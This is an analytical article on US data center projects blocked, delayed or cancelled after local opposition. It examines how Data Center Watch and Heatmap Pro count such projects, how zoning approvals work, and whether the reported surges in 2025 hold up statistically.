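# Data center projects blocked, delayed or cancelled by local opposition in the United States

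## What did the two reports find, and who decides whether a data center is built?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software, including software for training and using AI models. American companies built them for years without attracting much attention outside the industry. Now residents in most states are organizing against new ones, and in January 2026 news outlets covered two reports that counted projects blocked, delayed or cancelled after local opposition.

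*125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, a report by Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centers across the country, found that 20 projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed from late March to June 2025. "Blocked" means that officials refused the project or the developer withdrew it, and "delayed" means that it fell behind schedule while the developer kept seeking approval. In those months, 53 local groups in 17 states were fighting 30 projects, so about two-thirds of the projects under protest had stopped or slowed. The $98 billion exceeded the total Data Center Watch had previously recorded since 2023.

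That figure was already public before January 2026, and the events it covered were at least six months old by then. Data Center Watch (2025) announced the report in its newsletter of November 14, 2025, which already listed coverage by NBC News, Wired and The Hill. The Associated Press story *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) repeated the figure on January 3, and S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) rounded it up to $100 billion on January 29.

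The other count came from Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, which published it in mid-January 2026 using figures from its paid data service, Heatmap Pro. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* had repeated the figures by January 14. According to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, Heatmap Pro found at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, up from 6 the year before. Together, the 25 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. Residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned data centers.

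The two headline numbers are not directly comparable. Data Center Watch added up planned investment over three months and included delayed projects, while Heatmap Pro counted projects over a year and excluded delayed ones.

### Who is counting

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. Its website has described it as a consulting firm that monitors activist groups, elected officials and social media so that clients can judge the political risks to large projects. It publishes free summaries and sells the rest. It priced the full report behind the $98 billion figure at $2,500. For the second half of 2025, Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* advertises an eight-slide deck and a 36-page analysis that comes with the full project-level data. This makes the later totals hard for outsiders to check. The first report, *$64 billion of data center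 projects have been blocked or delayed*, publicly describes individual projects, with prices and dates.

Heatmap Pro sells clean energy and data center developers a database of local opposition, forecasts of sentiment by county and zip code, and advice on which messages are most likely to win approval. Heatmap's journalists also report on the service's data. This is good journalism when the data are good, but it also advertises the service for free.

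Both businesses sell warnings about opposition and do better when developers are worried about it, which is a reason to be careful with words like "surge". There is little reason to suspect either of inventing projects, since their customers know the market and a refused rezoning leaves a public record. Neither publisher campaigns against data centers. Data Center Watch declines to judge the merits of the activists' complaints, and Heatmap Pro exists to help projects get built. In an early write-up, Heatmap even called its data on contested projects preliminary and likely an undercount, which makes its own product look less complete. If commercial interest has biased the numbers, it is more likely to have affected judgment calls, such as which projects belong on the list and how much of a project's failure to attribute to its opponents.

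### What they are fighting over

In *Virginia is for … data centers?*, a report for the public broadcaster NPR, Murphy and Feng (2025) described about two dozen data centers along a Virginia state road, in gray, white and blue buildings that could pass for large warehouses. Elena Schlossberg, a local activist, could recognize them from a mile away by their rows of diesel generators, which supply backup power.

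A data center's computers turn electricity into heat, which has to be removed, often with water. The electricity comes from the regional grid, which also serves the neighbors, or from generators on the site, such as a gas plant or a solar farm. Building a private power plant takes time, and Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* explains that many developers connect to the existing grid because they are in a hurry.

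AI has led companies to want bigger data center sites as well as more of them. Training a large model keeps many thousands of specialized chips busy on a single job, and it helps to pack them close together because they need to exchange results constantly. Each chip can draw a kilowatt or more. The research group 451 Research, whose figures S&P Global published, expected American data centers to need 82.3 GW of utility power in 2026, up 28% in a year and more than double the level of three years before. It raised its forecast for 2030 from 117.1 GW in June 2025 to 134.4 GW that September and about 167 GW by December.

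A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The average American home uses a little over 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. At full capacity, a 100 MW data center therefore uses as much electricity as about 80,000 homes, and a 1 GW campus uses as much as about 800,000. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes 1 GW as enough for a mid-size city.

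Proposals span that whole range. Near Richmond, Virginia, DC Blox planned a 50 MW data center of up to 195,000 square feet for $500 million. In nearby Powhatan County, Province Group planned a 300 MW project of about 1.5 million square feet for $3 billion. A project near Port St. Lucie, Florida, would have used up to 1 GW and cost up to $13.5 billion. These plans imply a cost of $10 million to $13.5 million per megawatt. Three projects are too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate Data Center Watch's $98 billion corresponds to roughly 7 to 10 GW.

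### Who is at the table

A typical project starts with a landowner, often a farmer, and a developer who wants the land. The developer may be a data center specialist or an ordinary real estate firm, and it often builds for a tenant rather than for itself. The most sought-after tenants are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Sometimes a hyperscaler applies for approval in its own name, as Amazon did in King George County, Virginia.

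Residents may not learn who the tenant is. In Hermantown, Minnesota, the developer Mortenson would describe its client only as a Fortune 50 company. In Kansas City, Kansas, Red Wolf proposed a $12 billion campus with no named tenant. Companies also ask local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told S&P Global that these agreements keep information about energy and water use from the public.

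The electric utility has to agree to serve the site, and it may need to build a substation and power lines to do so. The utility's other ratepayers, including households, have an interest in who pays for that equipment. The county or city controls what anyone may build on the land and collects the taxes afterward.

Data Center Watch's first report points out that local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays. Spotlight PA (2026) quoted a similar explanation for the Trump administration's failure to speed up permitting.

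### From land option to power line

Procedures differ from state to state and even from county to county, and developers often pursue several steps at once. The usual order runs roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | What say residents have |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer | None |
| Application for rezoning or a special use permit | Developer files; local planning staff review | Written comments, once the application is public |
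| Recommendation | Planning commission | Public hearing |
| Vote | Elected county board or city council | Public hearing, pressure on members, the next election |
| Site plan | Planning staff or commission | Limited, mostly on whether the plan follows the rules |
| Tax agreement | Elected board, sometimes the state | Pressure on elected officials |
| Power supply and transmission | Utility and state regulator | Comments and objections before the regulator |

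The process begins in private. A developer usually pays the landowner for an option, a right to buy the land later at an agreed price, so that it doesn't have to buy a farm before knowing whether the county will let it build there. In Hermantown, state, county, city and utility officials knew about the proposed campus for a year before the city released internal emails confirming it in response to a public records request. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," a man who lives across the road from the site told Levy.

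If the site is farmland, its zoning probably rules out a data center, and the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which would change what owners may build there. With a special use permit, the local government leaves the zoning as it is but allows one particular use on one site, usually with conditions. Some towns have no zoning, and many places that do wrote their codes before anyone had large data centers in mind. Levy found municipal boards trying to work out where data centers fit in their rules, with some considering waivers and others drafting new ordinances.

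The planning commission, usually a panel of appointees, then hears from the public and makes a recommendation, which the elected body can ignore. In Fort Worth, Texas, the Zoning Commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, but the City Council approved the zoning two months later.

Residents have the most power when elected officials vote on a project. A rezoning is a political choice, and a council has wide discretion to refuse one. Its members also have to face the voters. In Matthews, North Carolina, a proposed data center would have funded half the city's budget. Mayor John Higdon told Levy that messages from the public ran "999 to one against" and that every member who voted for it would have lost office. The developers pulled the item from the agenda before the council voted. Some states also give neighbors a formal way to make a rezoning harder to approve.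 In the Kansas City case, Data Center Watch reported that protest petitions from nearby landowners meant the rezoning needed a supermajority.

After this approval, the developer still needs approval for a site plan, the detailed layout of buildings, roads and drainage. That decision depends mostly on whether the drawings comply with the rules, so general opposition to the project carries much less weight than in the previous step. The process can still be slow. Eight months after the commission's vote in Fort Worth, the developer still lacked an approved site plan and had to settle questions about city water regulations. For comparison, construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

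Many projects also come with a tax abatement, a tax reduction or waiver that a government grants to attract them. King George County approved Amazon's $6 billion project in December 2023, together with an abatement and a performance agreement. A newly elected Board of Supervisors voted in early 2024 to renegotiate. According to Data Center Watch, Amazon and the county were still arguing in March 2025 over whether the original agreement bound the county.

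Power comes last in the table because lines and substations are often the last things to get built, but developers seek it early. A promise of electricity is scarce and makes a site far more valuable, but the project can still be blocked over zoning. Maxx Kossof, an executive at the Chicago developer The Missner Group, told Levy that some developers who have secured power are thinking of selling their sites before they risk a zoning fight. Projects approved before their power lines are built can also face further opposition. Powhatan County approved Province Group's campus by three votes to two in October 2024, but the utility, Dominion Energy, would still have to install a substation and lines, which opponents could also contest. In Wisconsin, homeowners in Fredonia and Saukville formed a coalition against transmission routes for a data center in a different town, Port Washington, and took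 their case to the state's Public Service Commission, which chooses the route.

### Building by right

Developers often don't need the permission discussed above, because the existing zoning already allows a data center. They can then build by right, without a vote by elected officials. Residents lose the hearing and the vote that give them most of their influence, and can oppose the project only through the site plan, any separate permits for things like water or power, and the courts.

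DC Blox's original plan for a data center near Richmond raised concerns about noise and appearance. The Henrico County Planning Commission deferred the plan, and the company withdrew it in November 2024. Three months later, DC Blox proposed a single-story building of 65,000 square feet, a third of the original size. It had moved the building farther from homes, to a part of the same property that needed no rezoning. The county still had to approve a site plan, but the project no longer needed a political vote.

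By-right development depends on the zoning code, which local governments can change. In October 2024, officials in Peculiar, Missouri, moved to remove data centers from the city's zoning ordinance, which ended a $1.5 billion proposal. A year later, the borough of Archbald, Pennsylvania, considered an overlay, an extra layer of zoning rules, that would allow data centers in certain areas. Residents filled the council meeting and asked for stricter rules that they had drafted themselves. They had reason to attend at that stage, because there may be no later vote once an ordinance allows data centers outright.

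## How does Data Center Watch decide that a project was blocked or delayed?

The free summary of the $98 billion report doesn't list its 20 projects, but Data Center Watch's first report, from May 2025, lists all 16 behind its $64 billion total. It gives a short history of each project and a dollar value for 13 of them, so readers can rebuild that total and see how the researchers applied their rules.

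### Where the researchers looked

Data Center Watch built its database from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) wrote that human analysts and large language models compiled it. Data Center Watch updates the database continuously and warns that some of the figures are estimates.

The researchers covered 28 states, chosen because hyperscalers had data centers of more than 50 MW in planning or development there. They used this threshold to choose states and the districts where they reviewed politicians' statements, but smaller projects could still be listed. The list includes DC Blox's plan near Richmond, which was for exactly 50 MW, and a $100 million project in Cascade Locks, Oregon, which was probably 10 MW or less if it cost about as much per megawatt as the three projects priced earlier. Projects in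 states without any large hyperscaler plans were outside the search, even if they faced strong local opposition.

Data Center Watch's definition of opposition includes attempts to stop a data center or the power lines that would supply it, as well as campaigns for stricter zoning or new taxes on data centers. A project that a county has approved can still appear on the list because people are fighting its substation.

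### The two labels

Data Center Watch counts a withdrawn project as blocked only if the developer withdrew it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause may be a longer regulatory review, a temporary denial, a lawsuit, or opposition strong enough to make the developer change or postpone its plans.

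If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch relabels it as delayed, because opposition still disrupted its schedule. If the developer instead proposes a similar project at a different site nearby, Data Center Watch counts it as a separate project and leaves the original as blocked.

The rule about nearby sites greatly affects the total because of one developer. Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024, after residents pressed local authorities not to approve the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the whole $14 billion as blocked. That is reasonable for tracking whether residents kept a data center off a particular piece of land, but the figure does not measure investment that the Phoenix area lost.

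The researchers seem to have applied the rule about revivals less strictly. DC Blox's smaller building on the same property looks like a revival, but they still list the project as blocked, at its original price of $500 million. Even though the building is much smaller, it does not fit the rule for new projects, which requires a different location.

Data Center Watch's choice between "blocked" and "delayed" can depend on what a developer says about its intentions, and a developer with money invested in a site has reasons to sound hopeful. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a proposal in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024, and Data Center Watch labeled that project blocked. In October, Provident withdrew another proposal in the neighboring town of Burns Harbor, but Data Center Watch labeled that project delayed because Provident planned to revise it. Provident had not submitted a revision by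 March 2025.

All 16 entries in Data Center Watch's list describe opposition, and Tract's is the only large blocked project whose entry mentions a move. The list therefore doesn't support Exponent's more serious criticism, that several of the large projects listed as blocked had no local opponents and their developers had just moved to a nearby site.

### Rebuilding the $64 billion

These are the 16 projects, with their positions as of March 2025:

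| Project | Listed value | Label | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona (Tract) | $14 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then announced a similar project nearby |
| Peculiar, Missouri (Diode Ventures) | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City moved to take data centers out of its zoning ordinance |
| Chesterton, Indiana (Provident) | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
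| Near Richmond, Virginia (DC Blox) | $500 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then planned a smaller building on the same property |
| Catlett Station, Virginia (Headwaters) | $400 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew before a hearing |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon (Roundhouse) | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority dropped it after voters recalled two officials |
| Prince William County, Virginia (QTS and Compass) | $24.7 billion | Delayed | County approved the rezoning; opponents sued |
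| Culpeper County, Virginia (Culpeper Acquisitions) | $12 billion | Delayed | Planning commission voted no; county board had yet to decide |
| King George County, Virginia (Amazon) | $6 billion | Delayed | County approved it, then a new board reopened the deal |
| Powhatan County, Virginia (Province Group) | $3 billion | Delayed | County approved it; substation and lines still to come |
| Fort Worth, Texas (Rock Creek) | $750 million | Delayed | City approved the zoning; site plan outstanding |
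| Fairfax County, Virginia (Starwood) | $165 million | Delayed | County gave initial approval; state regulator reviewing power lines |
| Santa Clara, California (GI Partners) | $79 million | Delayed | City approved it on appeal |
| Warrenton, Virginia (Amazon) | Undisclosed | Delayed | Town staff approved the site plan; court ordered a halt of at least a year |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana (Provident) | Undisclosed | Delayed | Developer withdrew, planning to revise |
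| Manassas, Virginia (Amazon) | Undisclosed | Delayed | County postponed the hearing twice |

The six blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion, which Data Center Watch rounds to $18 billion. The seven delayed projects with a listed value add up to about $46.7 billion, which it gives as $46 billion. The combined total is $64.5 billion, so the headline figure is arithmetically correct, but it excludes the three projects with no listed value.

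Three projects account for most of the money. The largest, the PW Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, makes up 38% of the total. Adding Tract's project brings the share to 60%, and the one in Culpeper County brings it to 79%. The other ten projects with a listed value total $13.8 billion.

The list is also concentrated geographically. The researchers searched 28 states, but NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers* pointed out that the 16 projects were in only seven states and that nine were in Virginia. Those nine account for nearly three-quarters of the $64 billion total, and one very large project in Arizona accounts for much of the rest.

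Of the six blocked projects, developers withdrew four, worth a total of $16.2 billion. Officials ended the other two, one by changing the zoning code and the other by dropping the project after a recall election. None of the six ended with a formal permit refusal. The opposition may still have been strong, since developers often withdraw when they expect to lose a vote, as they did in Matthews, North Carolina. But the reason for a withdrawal is easier to dispute than the reason for a refusal, and Data Center Watch itself cautions that blaming a project's troubles on opposition alone would oversimplify them.

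### Approved, but still "delayed"

Seven of the ten delayed projects had already won an important local approval by March 2025. These seven account for about $34.7 billion of the $46.7 billion total for delayed projects.

A four-story data center in Santa Clara is the clearest case of a project that doesn't fit the definition of "delayed" very well. The city's planning commission denied GI Partners a permit for it in March 2024. The company appealed, spent five months talking to the community, and won City Council approval that August. By the following March, the project was moving ahead about five months late, but the developer already had the approval that opponents had held up.

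Powhatan County approved Province Group's application only about three months after the planning commission deferred it. The argument for still calling the project delayed in March 2025 depended on what might happen later, such as a fight over the substation. The Fort Worth case is similar, because opponents there promised to contest the site plan and the project's compliance with water rules.

Other approved projects were in serious trouble. Opponents had filed at least three lawsuits against the Digital Gateway. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In Warrenton, a court had ordered Amazon's project to stop for at least a year, and voters had removed every council member who supported it. Starwood's project in Fairfax County stalled in November 2022, returned in 2024, and then faced a new campaign against its power lines.

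The definition sets no minimum length for a delay, and the dollar total doesn't take length into account. The $3 billion held up for a few months in Powhatan County adds as much to the total as a permanent refusal would. The "delayed" label can also understate a project's problems. Culpeper County's planning commission voted unanimously against a $12 billion proposal in June 2024, and by March 2025 the project was inactive. Data Center Watch counted it as delayed rather than blocked only because the county board had not made a final decision.

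Blocked and delayed projects are therefore best counted separately. Opponents had stopped $17.8 billion of projects, at least temporarily and at those sites, according to the first report. The other $46.7 billion was labeled delayed, which can mean anything from a court-ordered halt to a slow approval.

### What the dollars measure

The value given for each project is usually the announced investment, which is the amount the developer says that it, its partners or its tenants would spend if they built everything in the plan. For a large campus, that spending would take many years. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, the source of the $98 billion figure, accurately calls this "potential investment".

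When a project fails, most of this money has not been spent, so it is not lost. The developer loses what it paid for options, lawyers and engineers, and perhaps some of the value of the land. Amazon's site in Warrenton was a $39 million plot, but that is tiny next to the cost of a large data center. The developer can also invest somewhere else, as Tract did.

Announced figures are not very reliable even as forecasts. Developers have an incentive to announce large numbers when they ask a county for a rezoning or a tax abatement. Plans also shrink, or stall for lack of a tenant. Some developers include the computers in their figures, which in an AI data center can cost more than the building, while others count only the land, the construction, and the electrical and cooling equipment.

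The first report is also inconsistent in how it treats land prices. The $79 million it lists for Santa Clara is what GI Partners paid for the property, and doesn't include the cost of the data center itself. The researchers also had a land price for Warrenton, but recorded that investment as undisclosed. Neither choice changes the $64 billion total much, but they suggest that the researchers used whatever figures were public. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* likewise describes its later total as a sum of "publicly disclosed values".

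Egan, writing for the market research firm Industrial Info Resources in late 2025, reported that the firm was tracking 112 cancelled or delayed data centers in the United States, worth about $58 billion. All were originally due to start construction between January 2025 and December 2027. The firm's count includes more than five times as many projects as Data Center Watch's second-quarter count, but their total value is only about 60% as large.

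The average project on Industrial Info's list was worth about $520 million, against $4.9 billion for Data Center Watch's 20. Industrial Info's average is close to the average of about $590 million for the 1,697 active projects in its own database, so Data Center Watch's projects are unusually large. This is probably partly because giant campuses attract the protests and news coverage that its researchers search for. It may also be because Data Center Watch records the full announced cost of a campus, while Industrial Info may record only the phases due to start soon. If so, much of the $98 billion is money that nobody planned to spend for years.

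### Inside the $98 billion

Levy reported that the 20 projects in the second-quarter report were in 11 states, and NBC News' *Study shows state and local opposition to new data centers is gaining* named Indiana, Kentucky, Georgia and South Dakota among the states with key projects. Neither named the largest projects or gave their values. If the total was as concentrated as the first report's, three projects would account for about $77 billion of it and the other 17 for about $21 billion. This split is only an illustration, but it shows how much a headline total can depend on two or three announcements.

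The split between blocked and delayed projects comes from Taft's (2025) WIRED article *The Data Center Resistance Has Arrived*, which gives 8 blocked and 9 delayed. Those add up to 17, which leaves three of the 20 projects unaccounted for.

The 66% rate is close to 20 projects out of 30 (66.7%), whereas 17 out of 30 would be 57%. So the researchers must have included the three extra projects when they calculated the rate.

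The most likely explanation is that the three projects stalled for a reason that didn't quite fit either label. Levy described the 20 projects as facing both local opposition and "state-level pushback". Data Center Watch also mentions the "suspension" of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota, which it connects to lawmakers rolling back tax abatements. The Minneapolis Fed's *Massive data centers lay roots in the Ninth District* listed four suspended projects across Minnesota, Wisconsin, Montana and the Dakotas as of October 1, 2025. If the researchers counted three suspensions in the total but in neither category, the numbers would add up. This is a guess, though, and the report and the article may simply disagree.

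If the guess is right, it is unclear what belongs in the count, because a state legislature ending a tax break is a different kind of obstacle from neighbors opposing a project at a town hall. Developers may also give another reason. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *As huge data centers spread across country, developers are halting projects* (2025) reports that the companies behind several halted projects in Minnesota, including one that Amazon abandoned in Becker, blamed the state's slow permitting.

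Other outlets blurred the distinction between blocked and delayed when they repeated the numbers. S&P Global called the 20 projects "delayed or canceled" and later described them as derailed. Egan wrote that opposition groups had blocked two out of three projects. By WIRED's figures, they had blocked 8 out of 30, or 27%. If the three unexplained projects were also blocked, the share would be 37%.

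### What the 66% can show

The 66% covers only projects under protest, and Heatmap Pro's figures suggest that nobody was fighting most of the country's planned data centers.

The two-in-three rate is also not a reliable estimate of residents' chance of stopping or slowing a data center by starting a protest, because two effects may push it up. Groups may be more likely to organize where a project already looks vulnerable, for instance because it needs a rezoning from a hesitant council. The researchers may also be more likely to notice a protest that worked, because a withdrawn application makes the local news and a failed petition might not.

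Data Center Watch's summary also gives no comparison group. Large construction projects often run late, and data centers wait for transformers, grid connections, tenants and financing. To learn how much protest adds to delays, one would need to know what share of similar projects without protesters fell behind in the same three months. The 66% figure would be striking if that share were 10%, but much less so if it were 50%.

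The count could also be too low, because it stops at the end of June and some of the ten protested projects still on schedule then may have failed later. A better measure would follow all 30 projects until each was built or abandoned, which would also show how many of the delayed projects were eventually built.

### Did one quarter exceed everything since 2023?

Data Center Watch wrote that the $98 billion was more than "all disruptions tracked since 2023". NBC News made a slightly stronger claim, that the value for three months exceeded the total for the previous two years. The $64 billion total covered 2023 to late March 2025.

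The first report, however, gives its research timeline as May 2024 to March 2025 and also says that it covers the past two years. Some events on its list happened before May 2024, which suggests that the timeline describes when the researchers were working. For example, Cascade Locks dropped its project in July 2023. But the other five blocked projects all ended between May and November 2024.

Opponents may have stopped fewer projects in 2023. But researchers who started looking in May 2024 would also have found ongoing fights more easily than projects that had been quietly dropped a year earlier. If they missed some of those projects, the earlier total is too low and the comparison overstates the increase.

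A few missed projects could reverse the result. The gap between the two totals is about $34 billion, which is less than the Digital Gateway and Culpeper County projects combined, and the project counts are close, at 20 against 16. The quarter exceeded everything Data Center Watch had tracked since 2023, but it may not have exceeded all the blocked and delayed projects from that period, including those the group missed.

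The weaker claim, that the pace picked up, is much safer. If the $64 billion covers only the 11 months from May 2024 to March 2025, it averages about $17 billion per quarter, and the later quarter's $98 billion is more than five times that. If it covers the full 27 months from January 2023, the average is about $7 billion per quarter, and the increase is almost fourteenfold. Even on the shorter timeline, the researchers would have to have missed nearly $300 billion of blocked and delayed projects for there to have been no acceleration, which isn't believable for a group that was searching local news in 28 states.

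The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. By the second quarter, Data Center Watch had an established database and more practice, so it probably found a larger share of the disrupted projects. It is also unclear whether a project on the first list could be counted again if it met a new obstacle. If the Digital Gateway was counted twice, it alone would account for a quarter of the $98 billion. Developers were also proposing more and larger data centers in 2025, so the value of disrupted projects could have risen even if opponents had become no better at stopping them.

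The report's title refers to a "125% surge", but the summary doesn't say what grew by 125%. It can't be the dollar total, because $98 billion is only about 53% more than $64 billion.

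## Did cancellations really quadruple in 2025?

Heatmap Pro's claim of a surge is easier to test than Data Center Watch's because it is based on three small numbers. Gizmodo reports them as 2 cancelled projects in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The count rose 4.2-fold from 2024 to 2025, so "quadrupled" is accurate. But the count could have risen by chance, because developers proposed more projects, or because researchers got better at finding cancellations, so it doesn't show that residents became four times as likely to stop a data center.

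Of the 25 cancellations, 21 came in the second half of the year. The 4 in the first half were just above the 2024 average of 3 per half-year, so nearly all of the increase came after June. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, a real estate newsletter article, places the peak in the third quarter, which must therefore have had at least 11 cancellations, more than 2023 and 2024 combined.

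### What Heatmap counted

Heatmap published the figures on January 12, 2026, in an article by Robinson Meyer. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study for the consultancy Carbon Direct, describes Heatmap Pro's work on contested projects as an analysis of the press record, so the count probably depends a lot on what local news outlets chose to cover. Heatmap advertises more than 50 data sources, but that number is for its whole platform, which also covers clean energy.

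A project counts as cancelled if the developer dropped it or officials refused it after local opposition. Heatmap's *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* described several events from one week in September 2025. Prince George's County, Maryland, paused all data center permits, which is a moratorium and not a cancelled project. DeKalb, Illinois, refused a solar company's "boutique data center", and Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before it expected to lose a vote. Both of these are cancellations, and a simple count of projects gives them equal weight despite their difference in size.

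Developers can propose a cancelled project again. According to Gutierrez, Google's last-minute withdrawal let it refile in three months, whereas a refusal would have meant waiting a year.

The 4.7 GW that Heatmap Pro attributed to the 25 projects is a minimum, and the real figure may be much higher, because developers often don't disclose how much power they want. Carbon Direct listed 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. It found a stated capacity for only 15 of them, which totaled about 8.2 GW.

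### Where the projects were

Most of the cancellations were in states served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid across a region from New Jersey to northern Illinois. CRE Daily names Virginia and Indiana as examples. The cancellations may be concentrated in these states because that is where developers want to build. They may have little to do with the grid itself, since PJM covers only part of Indiana. Heatmap found that opposition was most common where companies had proposed and built the most data centers, which is why Virginia led its list of contested projects.

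Most were also in states that Donald Trump won in 2024, such as Kentucky and Indiana, and in counties that voted for him. Developers need large, cheap sites, which are usually in rural areas, and most rural counties voted for Trump. These locations therefore don't show that his supporters object more than other people do. Heatmap's *Trump Country Turns on Data Centers* later found that 129 of the 222 projects that had ever met opposition were in Republican-voting areas and 93 were in Democratic ones, a fairly even split.

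Heatmap Pro found no cancellations in Texas in 2025, even though Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) reported that the state had 442 data centers planned or under construction. If Texas had a tenth of the country's planned projects and cancellations happened at random, the chance that none of the 25 would be in Texas is about 7%. If it had a fifth, the chance is less than 1%. So Texas probably does differ from other states, and a likely reason is that its counties have no general power to zone land outside cities.

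The zero also depends on the year in which a cancellation falls. In San Marcos, the planning commission refused a $1.5 billion campus in March 2025, and in August a council vote fell short of the supermajority the project needed. The developer returned with stronger promises about water use, but the council rejected the project by five votes to two in February 2026, after more than 130 public comments. Residents who opposed the project had therefore won both votes in 2025, but it was not cancelled until 2026. Gutierrez lists five Texas projects, but that list includes stalled projects and runs into 2026.

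### Could it be luck?

Suppose that nothing changed between 2024 and 2025, so that each of the 31 cancellations was equally likely to fall in either year. The split would then behave like 31 tosses of a fair coin. The probability that 25 or more would land in 2025 is

$$P(X \ge 25) = \sum_{k=25}^{31} \binom{31}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{31} \approx 0.00044$$

or about 4 in 10,000.

Cancellations aren't entirely independent of one another, as coin tosses are. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) describes a single session in which the planning commission in Fayetteville, Georgia, refused two data centers. A win in one county can also encourage opponents in the next. But even if every cancellation came in a pair, making the real comparison 3 events against 12 or 13, chance would produce such a lopsided split only 1 or 2 times in 100,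 so it is a poor explanation for the rise in 2025. Chance could more easily explain the earlier increase from 2 to 6, since a fair coin gives 6 or more heads in 8 tosses about 14% of the time.

Heatmap Pro's count quadrupled, but luck makes it very uncertain how much the underlying cancellation rate rose. Under the same assumption of independence, the 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 1.7-fold to 12-fold.

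### More proposals to cancel

A county that receives four times as many applications will probably refuse more of them, even if its residents' views haven't changed. *'Playing Catch-Up'*, an article from the real estate news site Bisnow, attributes part of the increase in cancellations to growth in the number of proposals.

To see how much this matters, take Heatmap Pro's 770 planned data centers as the number of live proposals in 2025. Twenty-five cancellations would then be 3.2% of them. The rate for 2024 depends on how many proposals there were that year:

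| Growth in proposals, 2024 to 2025 | Proposals in 2024 | Share cancelled in 2024 | Rise in cancellations per proposal | Chance of so lopsided a split if the rate per proposal stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 0.8% | 4.2-fold | 0.04% |
| Up by half | 513 | 1.2% | 2.8-fold | 1.3% |
| Doubled | 385 | 1.6% | 2.1-fold | 7% |
| Tripled | 257 | 2.3% | 1.4-fold | 31% |
| Quadrupled | 193 | 3.1% | Almost none | 57% |

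The last column repeats the coin-toss calculation with a weighted coin. If proposals doubled, about two-thirds of the cancellations should fall in 2025 even if nothing else changed, so 25 out of 31 is not very surprising. If proposals tripled, the counts are weak evidence that residents had become more successful.

The available figures suggest that proposals grew substantially, but they don't compare 2024 with 2025 directly. In late 2025, Egan counted 1,697 active projects due to start construction over three years. In 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reported 3,146 for the five years from 2026 to 2030. That is 85% more projects in total but only 11% more per year, which probably understates the growth because developers haven't yet announced many of the projects that will start in 2029 or 2030. 451 Research's forecast of data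 center power demand in 2030, published by S&P Global, rose by 43% between June and December 2025.

The number of planned data centers is uncertain. Axios reported 595 planned or under construction in Virginia. Together with the 442 in Texas, that makes 1,037, more than Heatmap Pro's 770 for the whole country. The higher figures come from a pro-tech advocacy group and a federation of technology trade associations. They include data centers already under construction and may also count each building on a campus separately. A larger denominator lowers the cancellation rate in both years, so the comparison depends more on how fast the number of planned data centers grew than on its size.

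Growth of 50% to 100% in a year seems plausible given these figures, though this is a rough guess. Cancellations per proposal would then have risen two- to threefold.

Growth in proposals is a worse explanation for the rise in cancellations within 2025. Cancellations jumped from 4 in the first half of the year to 21 in the second, and developers surely didn't have five times as many active proposals by then. Many applications from the previous winter might have come up for a vote at about the same time, but there would have had to be an enormous number of them to explain the increase.

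### Heatmap's reply

Heatmap's researchers argued that cancellations had risen faster than measures of data center growth. They pointed to electricity use, which rose about 22% at data centers nationwide while cancellations quadrupled.

This is a weak reply, because electricity use measures data centers that are already running, most of which got their approvals years ago. Uptime Institute found that cancellations typically come during land acquisition, zoning and planning, and that developers had not built anything at the sites it examined in early 2026.

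The total can also grow slowly while proposals rise quickly. Suppose a county has 100 data centers and adds 10 in one year and 20 in the next. Construction has doubled, but the total has grown by only 10% and then 18%. Similarly, electricity use could rise 22% while new proposals double or even triple.

New capacity is a somewhat better comparison, because it measures what companies added in a given year. Axios reported that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record. But data centers take a year or more to build, so most of that capacity would have needed local approval in 2024 or earlier. The right comparison is the number of projects that sought local approval each year. Those applications are public, but they are scattered across the files of thousands of counties and towns.

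### More people looking

Heatmap began tracking contested data centers only in the spring of 2025. It must have worked backwards from old records for 2023 and 2024, so it probably missed some withdrawals. Data Center Watch may also have missed some for 2023. By late 2025, fights over data centers were national news, and reporters may have become quicker to credit opponents when a developer pulled out, where they might once have reported an ordinary business decision.

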